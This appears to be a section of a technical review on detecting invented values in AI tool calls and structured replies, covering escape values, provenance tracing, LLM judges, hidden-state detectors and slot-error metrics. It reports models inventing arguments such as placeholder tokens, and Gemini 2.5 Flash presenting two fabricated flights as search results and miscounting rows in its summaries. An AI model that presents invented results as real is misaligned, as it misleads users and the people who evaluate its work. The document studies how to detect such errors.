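For fields that have to stay, a nullable type or another escape value is a simple way to let the model report that a value is missing. This worked completely for GPT-5.5 in Usman's test but failed for most of the smaller models, so a developer has to test it with the model the application will use. None of these studies compares status fields with nullable ones. A status field gives the application more information, but the model can get the status wrong too, for example by inventing "breakfast included" and labelling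 it "stated". Given how often large schemas failed in *ExtractBench*, it makes sense to save status fields for values where a mistake would cause serious problems.

A model can follow an instruction not to guess only if the schema allows an escape value, such as an empty one. OpenAI's guide warns that a model will try to fill the schema even when the input is unrelated, and suggests telling it to return empty values in that case. This combines the instruction with an escape value. Usman tested the instruction only in prose and with the schema that had no escape value, and so did not measure the effect of combining the two.

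Escape values can also lead to omissions, because a model may write `null` when the answer is in the conversation. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system that extracts data about battery experiments, handles this trade-off by measuring both coverage, the share of fields for which the model gives a value, and conditional error, the share of those values that are wrong. The aim is to maximise coverage while keeping conditional error below a set limit. A model that writes `null` in every field gives no wrong values, but its coverage is zero.

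Whether an escape value reduces the total number of errors depends on how often the model misuses it. Suppose it cuts the invention rate from c to c′ but makes the model omit a share o of the values that the conversation does supply. The change reduces errors only if

u × c′ + (1 − u) × o < u × c.

If 2% of fields have no answer and the escape value stops all invention in them, it still causes more errors than it prevents once models also use it in more than about 2% of the fields that do have an answer. An omission usually does less harm than an invention, since an application can detect an empty field and request the value, so a developer might accept several omissions to prevent one invention. Usman doesn't report how often models used the escape value when the answer was present, but this could be measured, because the benchmark includes versions of its inputs with the replies or the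 transcript restored.

If the user knows the missing value, the model can ask for it instead of inventing it or leaving it out. This works for the number of guests but not for the breakfast, which requires another search. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, measured how often models ask when a user leaves out something a tool needs. They used 200 conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with one required value withheld until a later turn. Gemini 3 Pro asked a question in 85% of conversations and GPT-5.4 in 44%. Some models trained specifically to call tools asked far less often, including an 8-billion-parameter xLAM model at 19.5% and Hammer-2.1-7B at 0.5%. The study counted questions at any point in the conversation, so these figures may include questions about something other than the missing value.

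Models that didn't ask for a missing value sometimes called the tool with an invented placeholder, such as "my_token" for an access token. The benchmark's grader often didn't detect this, because the benchmark supplied the missing value on the next turn, the model repeated the call correctly, and the final state matched the reference. A real booking tool might already have reserved a room on the first call.

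Zhao and colleagues also tried intercepting calls that contained a value the model had not been given. In one version, software withdrew the first such call and told the model not to use a tool on that turn. Models then asked more often, but nearly all completed fewer tasks correctly. In the other, software replaced the call with a fixed reply declining to act, but only on the turn where the value was missing. Task success stayed the same or improved. An application that can recognise an unsupported value before the call runs can therefore block the call without relying on the model to ask.

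## Methods for tracing a value back to its source

A person can grade the Lisbon card by reading the transcript, but an evaluator with thousands of conversations needs software for most of the work. The available methods range from a text search, which takes very little compute, to a detector that needs access to the model's internal calculations. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, uses the term "argument provenance" for where the values in a tool call came from. It matters because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when it receives wrong or untrusted values.

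Before tracing a value, a program can check that the tool call is possible. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a step that rejects a call if the tool doesn't exist or the arguments don't match the names and types in the tool's schema. Like a format check, this step needs no language model and would pass everything on the Lisbon card.

### Matching text

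The cheapest way to look for a source is a text search:

1. Collect the messages and tool results that came before the output.
2. Convert the conversation and the value to a common form, with lower-case letters, digits in place of number words and one format for dates.
3. Search for the value as a whole word or number.
4. If the search finds nothing, send the value to another check.

The search has to use whole numbers because "2" also occurs inside "120", the price of a room at Alta.

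On the Lisbon card, the search finds the city, Alta and its price, and the name Ribeira. It doesn't find Mar, 130 or 104, so it correctly flags them. It passes the outdated number of nights and misses Norte. It can't check `breakfast_included`, because users who want breakfast don't write "true".

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested how well matching values against the conversation works for tool calls. Of the grounded values, 73.2% appeared in the conversation, word for word or after simple normalisation. But so did 51.1% of the invented values, often because the model had combined unrelated pieces of the conversation. If one value in ten were invented, a match would lower the chance that a value was invented only from 10% to about 7%, and no match would raise it to about 17%.

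The text search had a reported AUROC of 0.670. AUROC is the chance that a checker ranks a randomly chosen good value above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Tracing a value works better when the program checks the specific place the value should have come from. Suppose the card listed Ribeira at 135 euros, which is Norte's price. A search of the whole conversation would accept the number, but a program that looks up Ribeira's entry in the search result would find 140 and report a contradiction.

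Matching can also sort values for later checks. Ma and colleagues use a program to put each argument into the first of five groups that fits:

- The value appears in the part of the conversation that the judge can see.
- It appears only in a part that the application has cut.
- It matches after a change of format.
- It is a default in the schema.
- It has no match.

These groups show what kind of check a value needs, but not whether it is correct. On one benchmark, 83% of the values whose source had been cut were correct, compared with 82% of those whose source was in view.

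### Pointing to a source and checking it

A developer can avoid searching for a value's source by requiring the model to name it. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, uses a prompt that requires this for every tool argument. The model must label each value as coming from the initial state, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message, its own invention or a fallback. For a tool result, it also gives the turn and field, so a program can look up that field.

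Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, apply the idea to answers about images, which a model produces with tools such as text recognition and a calculator. With each sentence, the model names a tool turn, gives the evidence and classifies the relation between them as quotation, compression (a faithful shortening) or inference. A verifier then calculates

v = v_turn × v_source × v_relation,

where each factor is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The cited turn has to exist, the evidence has to be in it, and the evidence has to support the sentence in the way the model claims. During training, a single failed record reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero.

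The same format would work for a field. This constructed record is for Ribeira's price:

```
{
  "field": "price_eur",
  "value": 104,
  "turn": "search result",
  "quote": "Ribeira, 140 euros",
  "relation": "quotation"
}
```

The turn exists and contains the quote, but 104 doesn't match 140, so v is 0. For Mar and breakfast, the model would have to leave the source blank or make up a quote, and a program could detect either. The outdated number of nights would pass all three checks, because "two nights" is a real quote that matches the value. A fourth check must confirm that no later message replaced it. The method also misses Norte.

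Checking the relation is the difficult part, because a quote that contains the value looks convincing even when it is about something else. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the conversation and showed four judges the surrounding text. Three judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of them, and the fourth accepted 2.

A model can also write a value first and find a quote to justify it afterwards. To test for this, Yu and colleagues remove the cited evidence and evaluate the answer again. If neither the answer nor its source record changes, they discard the record. This test and their other filters removed about 40% of the 23,655 examples they generated. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model invented the value, though, because the same fact may appear twice in the conversation.

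### Entailment models

People often express a value in words that a text search can't match. An entailment model can help in these cases. A program turns a form field into a sentence, such as "Ribeira costs 104 euros a night", and pairs it with a passage from the conversation. Kebir and colleagues' test of clarifying questions worked similarly.

The classifier can label a value as supported, contradicted or open, so it can separate contradicted values from invented ones, which a text search can't do. The search result lists Ribeira at 140 euros, so the classifier should label a different price as contradicted. Nothing in the conversation settles whether breakfast is included, so it should label that field as open. The claim that the search result listed Mar is contradicted if the classifier treats the list as complete, and open otherwise. Mar lacks support in both cases.

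For the number of nights, the result depends on which passage is checked. The user's first message supports "The user wants to stay for two nights" and the second contradicts it, so the program still needs the record of current values.

The wording of the sentence also has to settle whether the breakfast field records a wish or a fact about the hotel.

*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), a test of tool calls in conversations, uses a related model, AlignScore, to compare text arguments with a reference answer, so different wording can still earn credit. All other types of value have to match exactly. The same division makes sense for grounding, because a classifier that tolerates paraphrase adds little to a comparison of two numbers, such as 104 and 140.

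### Judges and the explicit-mention rule

A judge can read the whole conversation, the schema and the proposed call together, so it can handle references and implied values that simpler methods miss. The values it accepts depend heavily on its instructions.

Alkhouli and colleagues had linguists write 109 conversations involving 86 software interfaces. One person played both the user and the assistant and created the correct tool calls. To measure how many arguments a model invented, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the conversation, the model's calls and their schemas, and asked it to list the invented arguments with its reasoning. The prompt requires every value to be "EXPLICITLY mentioned in the conversation history", so an airport code that nobody mentioned counts as invented even if the user named the airport's city. When the tool needs new text, such as an email, GPT-4o-mini is supposed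 to evaluate the text's content.

The resulting score, the parameter validity rate, is the share of arguments that the judge accepts. It covers only calls to the right function. In symbols,

V = Σ m(t) × f(θ) / N, summed over every argument θ of every call t,

where m(t) is 1 if the call names the same function as the reference and 0 otherwise, f(θ) is 1 if the judge accepts the argument, and N is the number of arguments in calls with m(t) = 1. If a model calls the right function with eight arguments and the judge accepts six, V is 75%. (The formula as printed in *CONFETTI* seems to count the arguments of all calls in N, but the accompanying text restricts it to calls with the right function.)

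The researchers also ran the judge on the reference calls that the linguists had written as correct answers, and only 83.1% of those arguments passed. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72.4%, only 10.7 points lower. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now of historical interest, but the result for the human calls still matters because it suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not invent all of the 27.6% of its arguments that failed.

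Alkhouli and colleagues don't break down the other 16.9%, though they warn that the judge can make mistakes. There are several plausible explanations:

- **Derived values.** The prompt rejects airport codes outright. A calendar date worked out from "tomorrow" may fail for the same reason.
- **Defaults.** An annotator may have used a standard setting from the schema that the user never mentioned.
- **Human invention.** The annotators knew the user's goal because they were playing the user, so they could have entered a detail before the user gave it. They also filled in forms that rejected invalid values. In MultiWOZ, annotators added unsupported values under similar conditions.
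- **Judge errors.** GPT-4o-mini may have overlooked a value that was in the conversation.

The first two would be faults of the rule, and the third would be a fault of the reference calls. An evaluator can't just add 16.9 points to every model's score, because a model that asks for airport codes would lose less to the explicit-mention rule than one that looks them up.

### Why judges reject correct values

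Ma and colleagues provide evidence that judges find some correct values harder to accept than others. They tested seven judges, including open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments. They then calculated

gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p),

where A(p) is the share of correct values in group p that the judge accepts.

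For correct defaults, the gap ranged from 14 to 51 percentage points, although the judges could read the default in the schema. Defaults were correct about as often as the values in view (77% compared with 75%). The judges seem to have looked for a statement that the default applied in this case. The study makes it likely that defaults contributed to *CONFETTI*'s result, but it doesn't explain that result directly because it didn't include GPT-4o-mini or current frontier models.

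The gap was larger, between 56 and 81 points, for values whose source the judges couldn't see. The researchers had cut each tool result to 1,000 characters, because deployed systems often shorten old results to save space. In another test, they cut off the correct value and left a wrong one visible. All four judges in this test tended to rate the wrong value above the correct one, with AUROC between 0.27 and 0.40.

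An evaluator should therefore give the judge the full conversation, but that didn't help with values that have no exact match. Ma and colleagues' remedy, called DEREF, adds a step before the judge sees the proposed value:

1. A separate model reads the full conversation and the schema, but not the proposed value.
2. For each argument, it writes down the expected value and its source, or states that the conversation doesn't determine one.
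3. The judge reads this note and compares it with the proposed value.

The method raised AUROC for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.22. Hiding the proposed value matters because a model that could see a wrong value named it as the expected one up to six times as often as a model that couldn't. The method depends on the note being correct. Putting a wrong value into notes that had been correct lowered the judges' acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points on two of the benchmarks.

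For the Lisbon conversation, the first model should write that the stay is three nights and that nothing in the conversation determines the breakfast value. Comparing this with the card exposes both errors. If the model also lists the hotels that should appear, the comparison shows that Norte is missing, which checking only the values on the card would miss.

### A lenient prompt and a strict one

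*CONFETTI*'s rule is strict but allows some generated text, while other judge prompts are more lenient or even stricter. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests emotional-support assistants that can use tools such as maps and weather reports. Its detector splits the assistant's latest reply into small units of information and checks whether each one appears in the user's messages or the tool results. The *CAST* prompt treats unstated information in nearly the opposite way.

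| Question | TEA-Bench | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a source? | Concrete facts, and strictly anything with a name | Every argument |
| Can the assistant infer details? | Yes, if they are common sense | No, values must appear verbatim |
| What happens in cases of doubt? | Reasonable generalisations pass | The judge flags the argument |
| Are new suggestions errors? | Not in themselves | The prompt checks only tool arguments |
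| Does the judge flag missing values? | No | Yes |

*TEA-Bench* allows the assistant to describe a park as quiet or mention its trees once a tool has found the park. This suits a supportive conversation but is risky for a booking. A judge applying the same reasoning could accept that a hotel includes breakfast, since many hotels do, but would still flag Mar, a named place with no source. A judge using the *CAST* prompt would flag breakfast, Mar and the year in the check-in date, even when a calendar rule supplies the year. Neither prompt tells the judge to check whether a later message has replaced a value, so a judge using either one could accept the two-night stay.

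Sui and colleagues compared their detector with human labels on 150 replies. The published scores imply that it flagged 57 replies, 51 of them correctly, and missed 16 that it should have flagged. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70. Because the annotators followed the same instructions as the detector, this agreement shows that the detector applies the lenient rule fairly well, but doesn't show whether the rule suits other tasks.

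A judge that objects too often can lower an agent's success rate. *CAST* tested this by having a second model review an agent's actions before they ran. A prompted GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the correct actions, and the agent's average success rate fell from 31.7% without a reviewer to 22.8% because it kept revising correct actions. Two smaller models trained for the task rejected only about 18% and 15% of correct actions. With these reviewers, the average success rate stayed close to 31.7%, and the agent more often succeeded in all four attempts at a task. The reviewers also judged company rules and the choice of tool, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a strict grounding rule does by itself.

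The prompt in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) has the judge answer "uncertain" and suggest no corrections when it can't tell whether a conversation contains a hallucination. An evaluator can then send the case to a person, which seems better than forcing the judge to guess.

### A hidden record of what the user has said

In a test with a simulated user, the evaluator can know the user's goal in advance and track how much of it the user has revealed. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh use this method, which can be called a disclosure mask. Their simulated user is a language model with 122 billion parameters, and its goal is a complete tool call. For each argument in that call, it records a 1 if it has given the information and a 0 if it hasn't.

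In their example, the goal is a flight from Melbourne to Sydney on 26 March 2027:

| What the user has said | From | To | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to fly to Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne", when asked for the departure city | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent now books a flight, any date it supplies is invented, even 26 March, the date the user wants but hasn't stated. A grader that only compared the call with the correct answer would give this guess full marks.

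The mask is the start of a longer labelling procedure:

1. If the agent calls a tool that isn't part of the goal, a program labels the call as the wrong tool.
2. If the tool is right but an argument has a 0 in the mask, the program flags that argument.
3. If the flagged value appears anywhere in the user's conversation, the program removes the flag. This corrects cases where the simulated user forgot to update the mask.
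4. A 122-billion-parameter judge reads the remaining cases and removes the flag from any value that the user implied.

The automatic labels agreed with human labels 89% of the time, and the errors mostly involved implied information or formatting. The third step is a weak point. Half of the invented values in this study also appeared somewhere in the conversation, so a text match could clear an argument that the mask had rightly flagged. The researchers used automatic labels for training, but a person checked and corrected all the labels in the test sets.

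On the Lisbon card, a mask could cover the city, the date and the number of nights, but not hotel names or prices, which come from the search. It would flag breakfast if the goal included a breakfast preference that the user hadn't yet mentioned. The number of nights would be marked 1, so the mask alone would pass the outdated value. To catch it, the evaluator would have to store the current value and update it when the user changed the stay. None of this is possible with real users, because the evaluator doesn't know their goals in advance.

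### Reading the model's internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. These numbers may contain information about whether the user supplied a value, even when the output doesn't show this. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a detector, the Latent Critic, to use that information.

The Critic is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the original model, which stays unchanged. While the model writes a tool call, the Critic processes the same tokens, but its output is ignored. After the call, a special token prompts the Critic to write a label, such as "ok" or "ungrounded: date". In training, the Critic learned only from this token and the label after it, so it didn't also have to learn to write the call.

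The researchers compared the detector with several others on calls by Qwen3-4B. One was an external judge, another 4-billion-parameter model that they trained on the same 16,000 examples but gave only the text. Another was a linear probe, a simple classifier that used Qwen3-4B's hidden states.

| Detector | AUROC, main test | AUROC, harder test with different tools | Inventions caught at 1% false alarms, main test |
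|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 38.7% |
| External judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 28.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 3.8% |
| Token entropy | 0.674 | 0.485 | 1.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.639 | 0.460 | 4.7% |

The Critic and the judge also had to deal with calls to the wrong tool. The other three only had to separate grounded calls from those with invented arguments, but still did worse.

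An application that blocks calls needs very few false alarms. When the false-alarm rate was limited to 1%, the Critic missed more than 60% of the invented arguments, despite an AUROC of 0.966. This figure is imprecise because the test had only about 197 calls without invented arguments, and 1% of that is about two calls. With a limit of 10%, the Critic caught 97.2% of the invented arguments.

The two entropy methods measure uncertainty. Token entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, an evaluator samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

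H = −Σ p(k) log p(k),

where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. If ten samples give ten different dates, H is high. If all ten give the same date, there is one group with a share of 1, and H is 0.

Semantic entropy fails when a model invents a value confidently. A model that has learned that most bookings are for one person may write 1 every time, whether or not the user gave a number. The samples then agree, and the calculation never compares them with the conversation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that Qwen3-4B often assigned more than 80% probability to guesses but gave some grounded values low probability. On the main test, semantic entropy did slightly worse than the text search.

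Before calls that went on to contain an invention, the Critic gave "ungrounded" an average probability of about 20%. This rose to 95% once the model had written the name of the unsupported field, so the name was apparently enough for the Critic to detect that the user hadn't supplied the information. In another experiment, the researchers took the hidden state at the Critic's special token from a call with an invented argument and inserted it while the Critic was processing a grounded call. The Critic then flagged an invention 96% of the time, which is good evidence that it relies on these states.

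The results for a second model, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, are less encouraging. On the main test, the Critic scored 0.926 and the judge 0.903. On the harder test, they scored 0.649 and 0.630, and the gap between them was well within the margin of error. The Critic depends on the original model's hidden states reflecting that information is missing, and this signal weakens when the model performs poorly on the task. The comparison also used a small judge, so it doesn't show that using hidden states works better than having a current frontier model read the transcript.

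The Critic has a clearer advantage in speed. It added 58 milliseconds per call in a standalone test, compared with 884 for the judge and over 12 seconds for semantic entropy with ten samples. It can also identify which argument the agent needs to fix. After a blocked call, the agent recovered in 37.0% of cases when the message named the invented argument, compared with 23.9% when the message was generic.

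The Critic isn't designed for most of the Lisbon card. If the card were a tool call, it would probably flag breakfast, which the user never mentioned. But its training labels record whether the user supplied information, not whether the user later changed it, so it might not flag the two nights. The study also didn't test it on hotel names or prices copied from search results. Using this method requires running the model with additional weights, which most outside evaluators of commercial systems can't do.

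### Sending each field to the cheapest adequate check

No single method handles every field well, but an evaluator can divide the work by what each field contains. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, follow a simple version of this when they filter training data. A program first checks that each call uses a real tool with the right argument names and types, and a language model then checks whether the values come from the conversation. A fuller division for a card or tool call could look like this:

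| Kind of field | Cheapest adequate check | Result on the Lisbon card |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from a tool result | Look up the same item in that result | Alta passes; Ribeira's price is contradicted; Mar and its price are invented |
| A list of results | Compare it with all results that meet the user's conditions | Norte is missing |
| An exact value that the user decides | Compare it with the record of what currently holds | Lisbon passes; two nights is contradicted |
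| A date or other derived value | Apply the written rule and compare | 14 May 2027 passes if the conversation contains its own date |
| A default | Look it up in the schema and the list of rules | None |
| A true-or-false value or category that the user may have implied | Have a model derive the expected value, then compare | Nothing determines breakfast, so it is invented |
| An interpretive label or new text | Have a judge apply a written definition or check each fact | None |

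Only the methods in the last two rows need a language model for each value. The record of what currently holds may also need one, to recognise when the user has changed something, but the same record serves every field and every later card. The program should also save the source it found, so that a person can review a disputed result without rereading the conversation.

If the judge is uncertain, the next step depends on how the value will be used. An evaluator measuring a model can mark the field "undetermined" or ask a person. An application about to book a room should ask the user to confirm the value, because Ma and colleagues recommend against leaving high-stakes decisions to a judge alone.

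The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure rejects good values. The simplest way to find out is to run it on outputs that people have written or corrected, as Alkhouli and colleagues did, and then read each rejection. If most of the rejected values are airport codes or dates, a rule is missing from the list. If most are values that nobody in the conversation supplied, the reference answers need correcting.

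## Whether the prose and the structured content agree

The sentence and the card in the Lisbon reply give different numbers of nights, which a reader can see without looking at the transcript. Comparing the two parts of a reply is therefore an easy way to find some errors. It also covers the prose, which checks on form fields and tool-call arguments leave out.

### Agreement in two directions

Much of the research on this comparison comes from data-to-text generation, in which a program turns records, such as restaurant listings, into sentences. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, require the text to contain "all and only" the facts in the data. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) calls the same standard semantic fidelity.

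A sentence above a card doesn't have to repeat the whole card, so the definition needs some adjustment. Let P be the checkable claims in the prose, S the structured content, and M the part of S that the prose was meant to convey. The prose and the structured content agree if

1. every claim in P holds of S, and
2. everything in M appears in P.

The evaluator has to decide what belongs in M. For the Lisbon sentence, M could include the city, the length of the stay, the number of hotels and the fact that they are all within the budget. Similarly, when a program is supposed to select facts, Dušek and Kasner recommend checking in both directions only if the evaluator knows which facts the program selected. Otherwise, the evaluator can only look for unsupported claims.

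The card doesn't cover some claims in the prose. For example, it has no field for location, so it can't be used to check a claim that the hotels are near the river. The checker should mark that claim "not covered" and look for its source in the conversation.

A checker needs to test the prose against the structured content, and the structured content against the prose, when one has a qualifier that the other lacks. Suppose the sentence is "Alta includes breakfast on weekdays" and the card has `breakfast_included` set to true. If the card is correct, breakfast is included every day, so the sentence is also true. But the sentence doesn't support the card, which implies breakfast at the weekend too. A checker that only tests the prose against the card would miss this mismatch.

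### Agreement and groundedness on the hotel card

The Lisbon sentence makes four claims, and three of them agree with the card:

| Claim in the sentence | Card | Agreement | What the conversation supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotels are in Lisbon | Lisbon | Yes | Both are right |
| The stay is three nights | 2 | No | The sentence is right and the card is outdated |
| There are three hotels | Alta, Ribeira, Mar | Yes | The search returned three hotels, but Mar wasn't one of them |
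| All cost under 150 euros | 120, 104, 130 | Yes | The three hotels from the search do, but at different prices |

Agreement and groundedness are therefore independent. The sentence is grounded but disagrees with the structured content about the nights. Both give the same number of hotels, although one hotel is invented. That number, three, also matches the search result, so a program that compared only the counts would miss the invented hotel.

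Comparing the sentence with the card reveals the outdated number of nights but none of the card's other faults. The sentence doesn't mention breakfast or any hotel's name or price, so it can't conflict with the card on those points. A more detailed sentence could make a mistake in the card more convincing by repeating it. For example, if the model had relied on its own card and written "Ribeira is the cheapest", the sentence would agree with the card, where Ribeira costs 104 euros, but the cheapest hotel in the search result is Alta.

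### Slot error rate

The standard measure in data-to-text research counts errors and divides them by the number of slots, or fields, that the text should express. An early version appears in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015), which used it to choose among candidate sentences:

ERR = (p + q) / N,

where p is the number of missing slots, q the number of redundant ones and N the total. The formula has no term for wrong values because the system wrote placeholders, which software later replaced with values from the data. It also couldn't handle yes-or-no slots such as `breakfast_included`, which have no fixed wording to match.

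Language models usually write the values themselves, so they can mention the right slot with the wrong value. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a report on a competition to write restaurant descriptions, added value errors and repetitions to the count. *Search and Learn* (2021) counts wrong values but not repetitions:

SER = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots.

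This version suits a reply with a card, since repeating a correct value doesn't create a disagreement.

With the four slots chosen for M, the Lisbon sentence has one wrong value and nothing missing or added, so its slot error rate is 1/4, or 25%. Under the 2015 formula, the result would depend on how the program matched slots. A program that only checked whether the sentence mentioned the nights would find no error. A program that matched exact values would count a missing 2 and a redundant 3, giving 50%.

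The choice of M has an even larger effect. The card contains ten values: the city, the date, the nights, the breakfast, three names and three prices. If the sentence had to convey all ten, eight would be missing and one wrong, so its error rate would be 90%. A slot error rate means little unless the evaluator also reports which values the prose was supposed to include.

In the restaurant competition, missing information was the most common error, and systems that added less information tended to leave out more. Training data was one cause. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that a system made almost no errors in 100 hand-checked outputs once its training examples no longer left out facts.

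Large models now rarely add or omit facts when they turn short structured input into prose. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open-weight models turn sets of one to nine facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Their main judge, Kimi K3, found unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of outputs from the two largest models and missing facts in 0.3% to 0.5%, depending on how plausible the model found the facts. For the three smallest models, the figures were 3.6% to 12.8% for unsupported information and 7.1% to 9.7% for missing facts. The small models could barely write Upper Sorbian, which probably made their results worse. Scores also tended to fall as the number of facts grew.

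Some of the facts were deliberately false, to test whether models would replace them with what they had learned in training. When the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. A chat assistant could make the same mistake if a search returned an unexpected price and the model wrote a more familiar one in its sentence. Such replacements seem rare. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored sentences from false facts only 0.05 points below those from true ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the difference at 0.18, but its scores agreed less well with human ratings.

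### Entailment in both directions

Slot counting needs patterns that recognise each value in a sentence, and someone has to write those patterns for every new subject. Dušek and Kasner replaced them with an entailment model that had no extra training for the task:

1. A template turns each fact into a short sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub".
2. The model tests whether the generated text supports each fact. A fact without support counts as an omission.
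3. The model tests whether all the facts together support the generated text. If they don't, the text contains a hallucination.

In one example, the data describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The method reports an omission because the text doesn't say Blue Spice is a pub, and a hallucination because the data doesn't mention children.

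On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a handwritten checking script in 93% of cases on whether a text had any error. On a more varied dataset, it agreed with human ratings in over 75% of cases. These figures probably understate its accuracy, because when the researchers examined 100 disagreements from each dataset, they decided that the method had been right in 45 of the first set and 42 of the second.

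The method's accuracy depended heavily on how the text was worded. It matched expert labels 97.8% of the time on one system's outputs, close to the script's 99.5%, but only 70.0% of the time on descriptions written by people, where the script matched 88.5%. The method also rejected some reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under £20. Current language models would probably handle more of this variation.

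The method would fail the number of nights in the Lisbon reply in both directions. "Three nights" doesn't support the card's fact that the stay is two nights, and the card's facts don't support "three nights". The output would be "omission and hallucination", although the reply has a single conflict. An evaluator could try to separate conflicts from omissions by using the model's contradiction label, but the label isn't always reliable. In the Blue Spice example, the model gave an 87% probability that the text contradicted the fact about the pub, although the text didn't mention it.

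Claims such as "three hotels" and "all under 150 euros" are better checked by a program, which can count the options and compare the prices exactly.

### Field fidelity and the travel-agent study

The structured content in a reply is often a table that the model has copied from a tool result. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, ICML 2026 workshop) measured how accurately a commercial AI travel agent copied tool results. The study ran 50 queries in each of four conditions, 200 trials in total, using saved results from real flight searches. The agent received a list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it, so it didn't have to filter the list or interpret a request.

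In three conditions, the model wrote out the flights itself, as a Markdown table, as a block of JSON or under an enforced response schema. Mean field fidelity, roughly the share of values the model kept unchanged, was between 0.87 and 0.89 in all three, so enforcing a schema made almost no difference. Between 11% and 13% of table cells were wrong or missing, through errors such as changed times, shortened names and lost rows.

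The formats did perform differently on the largest flight lists. Some outputs lost rows without warning, and others broke off every time because they exceeded a streaming limit. Only the enforced schema worked, and it took 1.5 times as long.

The follow-up study, Hoang (2026), in *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, gives the exact measure. A program pairs each row in the reply with a row in the reference, using the flight number, date and booking source, and compares up to 15 fields. The score for a turn is

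F = matching fields / scored fields, if the reply has the right number of rows; F = 0 otherwise.

The zero is meant to reflect the harm of a missing row, since a user can't book a flight that never appears. The program standardises the formats, then checks for an exact match. This suits prices and times but can be too strict on wording, as in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues.

The Lisbon card shows a gap in this formula. Suppose the program pairs hotels by name and scores the name and price of each pair. The card and the search result both have three hotels, so the zero rule doesn't apply. Alta matches on both fields and Ribeira on one. Mar and Norte have no match, so the program ignores them, and F = 3/4. If Ribeira's price had been right, the card would have scored a perfect 1 even though one hotel was invented and another was missing.

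Hoang found the same problem after submitting the paper and rescored every turn with a stricter rule that gives zero if any row is extra or missing. This slightly lowered the scores of tables written by the model and hardly changed the others. Under the stricter rule, the Lisbon card scores 0.

An evaluator can also extract a record from the prose and measure its field fidelity against the card. The Lisbon sentence gives a city, a number of nights, a number of hotels and a price limit. Three of the four match the card, so the fidelity is 0.75. This equals 1 minus the slot error rate here because no fields are missing or added.

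### What happens as tables grow

The follow-up study used 24 scripted conversations in which users searched for flights and then narrowed the results. It compared two designs, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the model received every row and wrote a new table on each turn. In the second, which the company uses, software stored the rows. The model only turned a request such as "only afternoon departures" into filter settings, and the software filtered the rows and sent them to the screen.

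When the model wrote the tables, 45.7% of 339 turns were fully correct, compared with 92.3% when software delivered the tables. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, since the averages with partial credit were 82.7% and 98.2%.

The size of the table mattered most. When Hoang gave the model the first 5 rows of a flight list and asked for afternoon departures, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 44% for 25 rows and 6% for 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle longer tables but was right only half the time at 198 rows. Newer models can probably handle more rows. Software delivery was correct at every size in this test with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

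Most of the failures were incomplete or wrongly filtered tables of real flights. In 96 of the 99 failed turns that Hoang examined, nearly every field in the matched rows was right. In one case, the model showed 55 of 74 flights and then used its shortened table to answer the next request.

In 29 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the correct number of flights in its summary, as in "Found 48 award flights", but left out the table. In other runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 12 flights in its summary but listed 11 in the table, or reported 19 but listed 18. A program that counts rows could catch all of these errors.

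Checking that the prose and the structured content agree couldn't have caught a run in which the search never took place. Asked for flights under 10,800 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table of two invented flights with the summary "I found 2 award flights for less than 10,800 points." The summary matched the table, but the real data had 27 matching flights, and neither of the two was among them. The model then spent the rest of the conversation filtering these invented flights. Hoang later repaired the prompt, whose examples had encouraged such answers. After the repair, invented results remained only where the search had returned no data.

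Hoang works for the company that runs the agent, and the test covered only flight tables. The overall gap would also be smaller in a product that mostly shows short lists.

### Sending the data straight to the interface

In the fourth condition of the ICML study, the application sent the tool's flight records to the screen as separate data messages alongside the model's text, so the model didn't write the flights itself. Field fidelity was 100%, and the Markdown version took 3.8 times as long.

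The fidelity is perfect by construction because the rows on the screen are copies of the records that the evaluator uses as the reference, and the model cannot change them. The score therefore confirms that the software copies data correctly, but it isn't evidence that the model became more accurate.

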